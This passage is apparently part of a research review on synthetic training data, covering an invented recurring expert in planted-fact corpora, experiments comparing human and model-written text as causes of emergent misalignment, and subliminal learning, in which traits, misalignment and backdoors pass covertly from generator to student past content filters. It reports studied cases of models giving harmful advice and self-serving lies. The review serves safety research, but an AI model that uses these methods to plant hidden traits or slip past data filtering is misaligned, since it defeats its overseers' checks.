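Researchers could narrow down these explanations with little work. They could search the final training files for "Elena Rodriguez" under any title, since one cake student's output described her as a pastry chef, and count how often the name appears in ordinary samples from the students with β = 0. The most useful test would be to give the untrained models the opening lines of synthetic documents, stopping just before an expert is named, and see which names they generate.

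Until someone does this, the four other corpora make it likely that students learned the name Rodriguez from their documents, because it is so common there and otherwise unremarkable. Brzozowski and colleagues consider those four enough to establish the whole chain from generator to corpus to student. That claim is too strong, because there is no count from the untrained models and the result of the one near-control counts against it.

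### Which Claude model invented her

Brzozowski and colleagues name Claude Sonnet as the generator, but Slocum and colleagues, who made the corpora, say they used Claude 3.5 Haiku for most of their experiments. The released settings for all five corpora specify an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for the augmentation step, but they don't record which model wrote the first drafts. The software's default for that first step is either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, depending on the command. So Haiku produced the later version of the text, and a Sonnet model may have written the drafts.

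A companion paper makes Sonnet 4 an unlikely source. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine Claude models for fictional experts, using 30 prompts per model. Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers and Elena Rodriguez in 3%. If it had drafted the five corpora, the recurring expert would probably be Vasquez, although writing a short biography is a different task from writing a whole document. Rodriguez appeared most often in Claude Opus 4's answers (5 of 30) and never in those of models released after Opus 4.1.

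Brzozowski and Chung describe Rodriguez as the default expert of the previous generation of Claude models. They infer this from her appearance in the fine-tuned students and did not test any Claude 3.5 model. She could plausibly have come from either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Other model families repeat different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and GPT models used Elara Voss in up to 23%. GPT-4.1 wrote the X100 corpus, so someone checking it for a recurring engineer at Guild AI shouldn't start by searching for Rodriguez. The most frequent names also change between versions of one model, so two corpora attributed to "Claude" can have different recurring characters. Researchers should therefore record the exact version used at each step of a pipeline.

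Brzozowski and Chung also argue that models invent groups of characters who appear together far more often than by chance. Their figures support this better for some models than for others. When they asked Sonnet 4 for two scientists, Vasquez appeared in 60% of the answers, Marcus Chen in 30% and both in 23%. If the model chose each name independently, both would appear in 18%, a difference of one or two answers out of 30. For Opus 4, the observed rate was 20% and the expected rate was 10%. If such pairs are real, a researcher who removes one overused name from a corpus should also look for the names that usually appear with it.

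### Whether the name affects the belief

Even if the students learned about Rodriguez from their documents, that would not show that mentioning her helped instill the planted facts. The documents repeat the expert and the fact together, and a student can learn both without either depending on the other.

The best evidence suggests that belief doesn't depend on Rodriguez, the invented expert. When Slocum and colleagues removed the people and institutions from their documents to test credibility, belief stayed about as strong. A thorough edit would have removed Rodriguez too, but they haven't reported how many names remained.

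The edit to the students' activations is also inconclusive. It made students worse at predicting their training documents, but that measure counts every token, including names and stock phrases. A student could stop predicting "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" and still give the wrong temperature for a cake. Contrastive decoding is even further from ordinary behaviour, because it omits the chat format and amplifies what fine-tuning changed. Nobody has reported how often these students mention Rodriguez when a user asks about baking.

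Researchers could test this directly by replacing her name in each document with a different, randomly chosen one and changing nothing else. They would then train new students on the edited and original corpora and compare both with the untrained model. If students trained on the edited corpus produced her name no more often than the untrained model did, the documents must have been its source. If belief in the planted fact was the same in both groups of students, the repeated name did not contribute to it. Researchers could also add her at several rates to a corpus that lacks her, to find out how much repetition it takes for a student to learn an invented person.

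When a corpus is meant to plant a character, Rodriguez's personality could matter more than her name. Some of the recovered texts are letters and reports she signs, in which she is a confident researcher who finds everything groundbreaking. Thousands of such documents would train a student to write in her voice. The student may then learn her character as well as the intended one, and replacing her signature with a random name in each letter would not remove her manner.

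## Human-written and LLM-written text compared as causes of emergent misalignment

Vetter and colleagues came close to testing whether human-written or synthetic text with the same content causes more emergent misalignment. They searched for web documents that activate harmful personas inside a model. They fine-tuned some students on these documents and others on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from them. The synthetic text produced more misalignment, but the human-written text made many students incoherent, which complicates the comparison.

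### Finding persona features

The experiment used four open-weight chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. To make misaligned students, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. They also trained harmless students on good answers about the same subjects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both sets of answers.

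Each student then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, giving 240 answers. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. An incoherent answer therefore couldn't count as misaligned, however harmful it was.

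The harmful data produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the good answers never produced more than 0.4%. Claude's phrasing alone is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment, though it could still be necessary.

To find what the harmful answers had changed inside the models, Vetter and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that describe a model's activation at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had about 131,000 or 262,000 entries. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For each feature i, they calculated

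Δᵢ = (mean activation in the harmful student) − (mean activation in the harmless student)

over 44 prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found GPT-4o's toxic persona with a similar method, but they compared the fine-tuned model with the original. Comparing two students that trained on the same subject and the same generator's prose should cancel much of what those have in common.

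Most of the features that changed were unrelated to alignment. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each subject, then chose about 30 candidates per model. The features that became stronger included those for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make an assistant ignore its rules). Features for refusals and for the assistant's identity became weaker.

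### Testing the features by steering

A feature might become more active without affecting behaviour, so Vetter and colleagues tested each candidate by steering the models with it, adding a multiple of the feature's direction at every token. They looked for the highest misalignment rate they could produce while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

Steering with 25 of the 126 candidate features could make a harmless student misaligned. The strongest was a Gemma 3 feature that responds to prompts asking the assistant to become uncensored or evil. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for grandiose, villainous declarations reduced misalignment in the student trained on bad medical advice from 27.5% to 0.4%.

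As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from the same lists of large changes. The average best misalignment rate was at most 0.2%, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had chosen by meaning. The descriptions therefore helped to identify features that can cause misalignment. But fine-tuning may have caused it through other features, and the size of a feature's increase did not predict how well it steered.

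A direction that controls misalignment in one student may have a different effect in another. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted such a direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code. Removing it from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. They used averages of activations rather than sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't contradict the steering experiments, but it is a reason not to assume all misaligned students share one persona.

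### Ranking a million web documents

Vetter and colleagues next asked what sort of pretraining text these features respond to. The developers of the four models have not released their pretraining data, so the researchers searched one million web documents from an open corpus, divided equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation across each document's tokens.

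The top-ranked documents were often blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters. Many concerned villains, domination or coercive relationships, including first-person accounts by victims of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking or cynical writing on many subjects, so some features seem to track tone more than topic.

The ranking shows which documents activate a feature, but not which ones the model learned it from. As a check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest. They don't report the same check for randomly chosen documents, so training on web text in general could explain part of the increase.

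### Two training sets from the same documents

The main comparison used documents for three features: the evil persona in Gemma 3, rallying rhetoric in Gemma 2, and the language of abusive relationships in Llama. Vetter and colleagues took the top 50,000 documents for each feature and filtered them for quality and misaligned content. For each remaining document, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a question that the document could plausibly answer. GPT-4o-mini rated the pairs on how well the document worked as an assistant's reply, and the team kept the 1,000 highest-rated pairs.

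They turned these pairs into two training sets. For the human-written set, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, adverts and other web clutter. They instructed it to preserve the content, tone and meaning, but also to make the text read as a direct response from an AI assistant. For the synthetic set, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the document as a starting point. The human-written set is therefore human writing edited by a language model, and both sets were formatted as chats.

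Training used the same next-token loss as synthetic document finetuning, but applied it only to the answers, with the questions as context. The table gives the results for sets of 1,000 pairs. Each cell lists the percentage of misaligned answers, then the percentage of incoherent ones. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model.

| Student | Learning rate | Edited human documents | Synthetic pairs from the same documents | Synthetic pairs from the other Gemma model's documents |
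|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00001 | 0.4 / 46.5 | 2.1 / 4.6 | 1.3 / 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00005 | Not reported | 7.1 / 6.7 | 10.8 / 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0001 | 2.3 / 73.3 | 6.3 / 16.3 | 8.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.00001 | 2.5 / 20.0 | 2.1 / 4.6 | 1.3 / 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.00005 | Not reported | 7.1 / 7.9 | 3.3 / 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0001 | 4.6 / 32.1 | 10.4 / 9.6 | 5.8 / 10.4 |
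| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001 | 1.7 / 58.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0001 | 1.3 / 82.9 | Not reported | Not reported |

The human documents never produced more than 4.6% misalignment, while the synthetic pairs produced up to 10.8% with most answers still coherent. Misalignment was 17% to 35% after training on harmful advice, but those datasets were more than five times as large. Students trained on raw web pages, each paired with the prompt "Tell me about this", did worse than those trained on the edited documents and often wrote text that looked like a web page.

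In the last column, each Gemma model was trained on pairs derived from documents that the other model's feature had selected. Gemma 2 became more misaligned with these pairs than with its own, so the effect doesn't depend on a match between the student and the model that selected the documents. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs in both cases, so the content or the generator's style could equally explain the transfer.

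The comparison also has gaps. Some of the strongest synthetic results come from the middle learning rate, which Vetter and colleagues do not report for human documents. They also did not train a Llama student on synthetic pairs from the selected documents. The two Gemma models have identical figures at the lowest learning rate in both synthetic columns. That could be a coincidence, since 2.1% is only five answers out of 240, but a copying error is possible.

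### The effect of incoherence

Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so fewer answers from the students trained on human documents could count. At the highest learning rate, only about 27% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent after training on human documents. About 8.6% of those coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 7.5% after training on synthetic pairs. Gemma 3 still shows a difference among coherent answers, with 6.7% misaligned after training on human documents and 11.5% after training on synthetic pairs.

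These adjusted rates aren't a fair comparison either, because the answers that remain coherent in a badly damaged student may be unusual. In a control, about 11% of Gemma 2's coherent answers were misaligned after training on random web documents, a higher rate than after training on documents about villains and rallying rhetoric. Some of Gemma 2's misalignment may therefore come from damage to the model rather than from a persona it learned from the text.

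The least incoherent runs don't show whether human-written and LLM-written text differ in how much misalignment they cause, because the runs produced few misaligned answers and used different amounts of training data. With 500 human documents and the lowest learning rate, 4.2% of Gemma 3's answers were incoherent and 0.8% (two answers) were misaligned. The synthetic run with similar incoherence was trained on 1,000 pairs, and 2.1% of its answers (five) were misaligned.

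Vetter and colleagues also generated synthetic pairs from random documents, using the same generator and format as for the selected documents. At the highest learning rate, these pairs produced 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for pairs from selected documents. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds ratio for misalignment with selected versus random documents was 2.32 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51).

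Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content accounts for the larger share of the effect. These runs support this for Gemma 3, where the selected documents added more than half of the misalignment, but not for Gemma 2, where they added about 40%. Vetter and colleagues also acknowledge that the interval is too narrow, because the answers came from repeated questions to a few student models, each with only one random seed.

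The random documents used as a control differ from the selected ones in more than the selected feature. The selected documents had passed filters for quality and misaligned content, but the random ones apparently had not, since all 1,100 sampled documents were used, 1,000 for training and 100 for evaluation. The filter for misaligned content, rather than the sparse autoencoder, could have produced some of the difference.

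### What else differed between the two sets

Vetter and colleagues attribute the advantage of the synthetic pairs to "response structure or model-generated phrasing". They can't be more specific because GPT-4o-mini changed several things at once.

In the synthetic set, an LLM wrote each question and answer together, under an instruction to answer the question directly. In the human set, the author wrote the text for some other purpose and Llama added a question afterwards, so the text might respond to the question only loosely, even after editing. Both sets placed a question in the user's turn and a text in the assistant's turn, but they differed in how naturally the two fitted together. The paper sometimes describes this as a difference in instruction-response format, although the format was the same.

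The speaker's stance toward the content may also have changed. A web page about a manipulative character can describe manipulation from the outside, whereas an assistant's answer may recommend it. On the persona-selection account, only the recommendation would be strong evidence that the assistant is manipulative. GPT-4o-mini was told to keep the source's dark tone and add no warnings, so its answers could state harmful advice more plainly than the original author did.

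Length could also matter. The instructions for the synthetic set imposed a word limit, while those for the human set made shortening optional. The paper doesn't report the limits or the average lengths. Longer answers contribute more tokens to the loss, so two sets of 1,000 pairs can contain very different amounts of training text.

Chat models can probably predict another chat model's prose more easily than blogs and fan pages. Training on less predictable text generally changes a student's parameters more, which could explain the incoherence. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that students became more misaligned as the training answers became less probable under the original model, so unfamiliar text doesn't always reduce misalignment. The relation could reverse once the text is so unfamiliar that the student stops answering coherently, but no experiment has covered the whole range.

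To separate authorship from form, the experiment needs two more training sets: answers written by people and documents written by a language model. If M is the misalignment rate, the difference that Vetter and colleagues measured is

M(model, answer) − M(human, document) = [M(model, document) − M(human, document)] + [M(model, answer) − M(model, document)]

The first bracket is the effect of authorship among documents, and the second is the effect of form among model-written texts. Researchers could measure both with a set of documents that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the style of web pages. A set of human-written answers, which Vetter and colleagues propose, would show whether authorship matters in the same way for answers. All four sets would need to match in content and length, and researchers would have to compare student models that had learned equally strongly.

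Model-written documents would also be closer to the corpora that researchers use to plant characters. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on plain documents without a user's question, and none of these students were trained that way. The failure of edited web pages in the assistant's turn therefore doesn't show that human-written text would fail to plant a character if a model were trained on it as plain documents.

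### Changing the format but keeping the content

Li and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of form alone. They converted bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular tastes into code, and insecure code into advice. In one example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. They report that misalignment fell after conversion in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

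The music example changes almost nothing except the format, so its result is hard to explain by content. The medical example changes more than the format, because a function that checks whether someone may donate blood no longer gives a person advice. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect mainly to the code format, but they also describe drops after conversion in either direction. If insecure code lost some of its effect when they converted it to advice, the conversion itself may have weakened the data.

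They also found a way to predict which test questions a student will answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations to get a central point μ. The distance of a test prompt with activation h from the training data is then

distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73. Each correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, and harmfulness will be harder to predict for individual prompts. This pattern fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour can appear mainly near the training data.

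This measure could help explain Vetter and colleagues' result. If Llama's questions and GPT-4o-mini's questions are about equally close to the eight test questions, the cause is more likely in the answers. If GPT-4o-mini's questions are much closer, the questions could explain some of the gap.

### Whether human-written data can cause the effect

Vetter and colleagues state that every dataset known to induce emergent misalignment was generated by a language model. Earlier results from Wang and colleagues are mostly consistent with this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets of code, math and general questions, with roughly 1,900 to 6,000 examples each. Three contained flawed material: functions with security vulnerabilities, wrong solutions to math problems, and questions that were broken or violated content rules.

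Some of these students gave misaligned answers after only five to ten training steps, but they became incoherent at the same time. Among students below an incoherence limit, Wang and colleagues found misalignment under 1% for every dataset. The flawed datasets were only slightly and inconsistently worse than the sound ones, and the toxic persona was not very active.

They then had GPT-4o make minimal edits to the answers in four of the datasets. Many edits were hard to notice at a glance, but students trained on the edited answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. Model-generated phrasing therefore reduced misalignment here, probably because it suited the students and kept them coherent. GPT-4o was editing text for GPT-4o students, whereas in Vetter and colleagues' experiment GPT-4o-mini edited text for Gemma and Llama students, which may be why its editing helped them less.

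The wrong answers in the human datasets also differed in intent. People who write vulnerable code or fail at mathematics usually make honest mistakes, whereas GPT-4o wrote wrong advice because researchers told it to. An honest mistake is weaker evidence about the writer's character than deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment, particularly if it is more clearly malicious.

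Human data had a larger effect in another of their experiments, but only on a model that already misbehaved. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those answers suggested suicide to users with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human datasets raised the rate up to threefold without making the model incoherent. The misaligned answers were still mostly of the same few kinds, so the data seems to have amplified an existing fault rather than produced broad misalignment.

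Reinforcement learning offers a different way to test whether emergent misalignment requires another model's phrasing. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write its own answers and used a grader to reward the inaccurate ones. The model became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects they tried, although it never trained on another model's wording. The text was still machine-written, but it began in o3-mini's own style, so emergent misalignment can't require an unfamiliar generator's habits.

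Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) came closest to a human-written counterexample in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They fine-tuned seven models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for gain). Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement, and the answer was a fixed sentence of strong agreement or disagreement. The training sets had 36 to about 140 items, some of which the researchers edited so that half the answers agreed and half disagreed. Like the archaic bird names, these answers leave almost no room for prose written by a generator model.

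The students then answered moral dilemmas in which a harmful act is wrong by both its consequences and ordinary moral rules. Those trained on all three traits endorsed the act 44% of the time, compared with 22% for the original models. They also told more lies that benefited themselves at another player's expense, averaging 1.44 out of a possible three, compared with 1.03 for the original models. Lulla and colleagues trained other students on the same statements with the opposite answers. Those students scored below the original models on a separate questionnaire about the three traits, so the format alone can't explain why the first group scored higher on that questionnaire.

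These students learned openly selfish attitudes and then answered further questions about selfish or harmful choices, which is a narrower generalisation than going from car advice to robbing a bank. They also answered with numbers or a choice between two options. Nobody has reported how they respond to the eight open-ended questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. That test would need no new training data, and a clear rise in misaligned answers would contradict the claim that only machine-written datasets cause the effect.

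## Traits passed from generator to student through unrelated data

A student can acquire a trait of its generator from text unrelated to that trait. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. It affects planted characters because filtering and editing remove only what someone can find in a text, and this text shows no sign of the trait.

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in their 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it write material such as lists of random numbers. They discarded every output that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

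Code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning also transmitted preferences, though preferences for some animals transferred better than others. In another version of the experiment, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the generator to be broadly misaligned. They removed numbers with negative associations from its number lists, but training on the lists still made the student misaligned.

Number lists allow a very strict filter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), for example, accepts an answer only if it consists of whole numbers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. Cloud and colleagues also showed their filtered data to other language models, and none could identify the trait.

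### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, and their theorem helps explain why. Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared starting model and θ₀ + Δ the weights of the generator, where Δ is a small change that gave it the trait. On an unrelated input, this change shifts the generator's output by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

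The student starts at θ₀ and takes one training step to bring its output closer to the generator's. With a squared-error loss and a step size of η, the change in its weights is

s ≈ η JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether the student has moved in the generator's direction:

s · Δ ≈ η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the generator, whatever the input. It moves the student towards the generator whenever the change affects the unrelated output at all.

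Suppose, for example, that a generator and a student each have two weights, both starting at zero. The trait depends on the first weight, and an unrelated output is the sum of the two. Training raises the generator's first weight to 0.1, so its unrelated output also becomes 0.1. A student that imitates this output raises both weights equally, to 0.05, and acquires half of the trait without training on examples of it. If the student were built differently, so that its unrelated output was the second weight minus the first, imitating the same 0.1 would push its first weight to −0.05, away from the trait.

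The theorem covers one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing about later steps once the generator is far from the shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a whole training run on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a student to match only those extra outputs on images of random noise, and it then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

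On about 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity with that direction was only 0.0075, but when Kitkana and Arora removed that component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the three extra outputs as well as before. Even a very weak alignment can therefore add up over many steps.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a link between the two. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the generator's activations in a fairly constant direction, and that training a student on the numbers it then generates shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed the shift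 from the generator but kept the prompt, the preference hardly transferred. Adding the shift without the prompt was enough to transfer the preference. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

Hadley and Gultepe's results only partly fit this account. When they biased the generator by adding such a direction, the student learned a similar one. When they used a system prompt instead, the student acquired the preference about as strongly or more strongly, but they found no matching direction in its activations. The mechanism may differ between models, since they used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, whereas most of Blank and colleagues' experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and a later Gemma model.

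### What in the data carries the trait

An early proposal was that some numbers are entangled with some animals, so a model that makes "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable. Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transferred without such numbers. They traced most of the transfer to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where generators with different preferences would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how probable Qwen's number lists were under owl-loving and neutral prompts, and found that on average five tokens in a list accounted for 67% of the total difference.

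Researchers disagree on whether the order of the numbers matters. Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers across all of a generator's responses, which sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues saw the same in Qwen and Gemma. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with small models that had no chat training. They counted how often each number came first in a biased generator's lists, then filled an unbiased model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. The new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In some models, then, skewed number frequencies can transmit a preference for an animal, and they are the same kind of artifact as a recurring surname.

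Students can acquire other traits along with the intended one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for related animals, cities or colours rise along with the target preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students acquired a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task, and became better at counting letters, but the results depended heavily on the exact setup.

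A generator's writing style can also pass to a student. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained students on numerical labels from a generator that preferred a particular animal. In the panda experiment, the student's wording also became more like the generator's, even with animal names removed. Of 334 cases in which the generator and both students chose the same image, the biased student's wording was closer to the generator's in 168 and the control student's in 71. The labels contained no prose, so a student may pick up a generator's writing style even from data that a style classifier can't check.

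### Paraphrases by a biased model

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to a synthetic document. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals, and GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased them. Another model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the original, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no word associated with the animal. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and a control copy on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano had written without the prompt.

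The students trained on the biased paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the control, and eagles 11.1 points more often. Choices of wolves and elephants rose by two to three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. Because one model wrote both sets, its usual phrasing can't explain the differences.

The student picked up the generator's preference even when the text contradicted it. When a generator that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control did. Gisler and colleagues used a second judge to look for paraphrases that had softened or reversed the insults and, after a manual check, put these at 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

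Judging from the figures, each condition had only one student, so the error bars reflect variation between questions, not between training runs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the random seed used to generate the data can considerably change the strength of the effect. The dolphin and eagle results are large enough to take seriously, but the effects of two or three points may not be.

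Hadley and Gultepe cite Schrodi and colleagues for the opposite result, that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Gisler and colleagues describe that experiment as paraphrasing the prompts given to the student. The findings are compatible under either description, because rewording can disturb a signal already in the data, while a biased model adds its own signal when it rewords the text. If researchers use the original generator to rewrite a corpus for a style ablation and leave the character description in its prompt, the rewritten corpus may carry the trait as effectively as the original did.

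### Transfer between model families

Tang and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how much the generator and student need to have in common. They fine-tuned a generator to prefer an animal, trained students on its filtered number lists, and trained control students on lists from the generator before fine-tuning. They used Pythia and OLMo models, which come in versions that share some parts of their history but not others, such as the initial random weights or the order of the pretraining data.

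| Generator and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
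| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would predict in every row, so a shared start isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The last column overstates transfer for the weaker pairs because it leaves out every student that failed to beat the controls. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

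The effect passes between model families more easily when the student learns from the generator's probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues had students write the text themselves and trained them towards the generator's probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, several of them larger. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment can also pass when the generator only scores the student's text. A planted-character corpus contains no such scores, so students trained on it have less to learn from.

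Ordinary prose can also carry an attitude between model families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) reports that normal-looking text passed on positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, the UK and Ronald Reagan. A language model that knew the target had filtered the text for subtle hints of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews later analyses, which found that traces of the preference remained and that people and language models could often spot them. If those analyses are right, the transfer is mostly a failure of filtering. The student learns from faint content that any model could read, and the theorem isn't needed to explain it.

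### Why experiments disagree about when it happens

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the addition can have. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

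Feng and colleagues dispute Nief and colleagues' finding about rank, which came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving generator, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists for 40 passes didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. A small pilot can therefore miss an effect that appears in the full corpus.

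Differences in training settings may also explain other disagreements. Blank and colleagues argue that transfer needs an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, but Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both observed it with plain gradient descent. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students, trained with settings chosen by a search, named the target animal nearly every time.

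How strongly the trait appears also depends on the test prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving generator, using Qwen's default system prompt. In the best case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. This resembles the personas that appear only when a prompt looks like the training data.

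The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained and tested without the formatting that marks chat turns. Synthetic document finetuning trains on plain documents, so it might be less exposed to subliminal learning than these experiments suggest. But Tang and colleagues found strong transfer in models that had never had chat formatting. Nobody has run the comparison on planted-character documents.

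### Shared models in planted-character experiments

In most of the planted-character experiments described so far, the generator and the student come from different developers, as with GPT-4.1 and Qwen for X100 or Claude and Llama for the false facts. Covert transfer is probably weak in these cases, but it can't be ruled out because developers don't say how much of one another's output their models trained on.

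The bad-advice experiments at OpenAI are an exception. GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers and then trained on them without the instruction that had produced them, as in the owl experiment. The student could have picked up some of its misalignment covertly, in addition to what it learned from the advice itself. But covert transfer between copies of one model can't be the whole cause of emergent misalignment, because harmful answers written by Claude had a similar effect on Llama, Qwen and Gemma students.

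Using the same model as generator and student doesn't always increase the effect. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, answers generated by GPT-4.1 produced less misalignment than answers generated by Qwen. Their students saw the instruction to answer falsely during training, and that instruction already explained most of the falsehoods. In subliminal learning, the student is trained to reproduce the generator's output without seeing the prompt that produced it.

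When a model writes a corpus for a copy of itself, the risk comes from the generator's prompt, since an unprompted generator has no trait that its copy lacks. A long description of a character may well give the generator such a trait, at least while the description is in its prompt. The student could then acquire part of the character from what the documents state and part from the description's subtle effects on the generator's word choice. A matched control corpus wouldn't separate these two sources, because its generator never had the description in its prompt and the control student would miss both.

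Researchers could measure the covert part of the transfer directly by giving the generator the character description, having it write about unrelated subjects, filtering out every reference to the character, and training a copy of the generator on what remained. They would compare this student with one trained on text about the same subjects generated without the description. If the first student showed more signs of the character than the second, the difference would have passed covertly.

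Checking the generator's own behaviour is a weaker safeguard. Tang and colleagues gave some of their generators the preference for bears using documents written by Qwen3-32B. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start, the generators' measured preference hardly changed, but their students acquired much less of it. Two generators can therefore have similar questionnaire results but pass on different amounts of a trait.

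Using a generator from another model family is the simplest way to reduce covert transfer, but the student will still imitate what is visible in the text. The datasets of unsafe and sycophantic answers that Mukherjee and colleagues used had similar effects on Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba models. Editing out the generator's tone would reduce this imitation, but covert transfer could still occur if the student is a copy of the generator.

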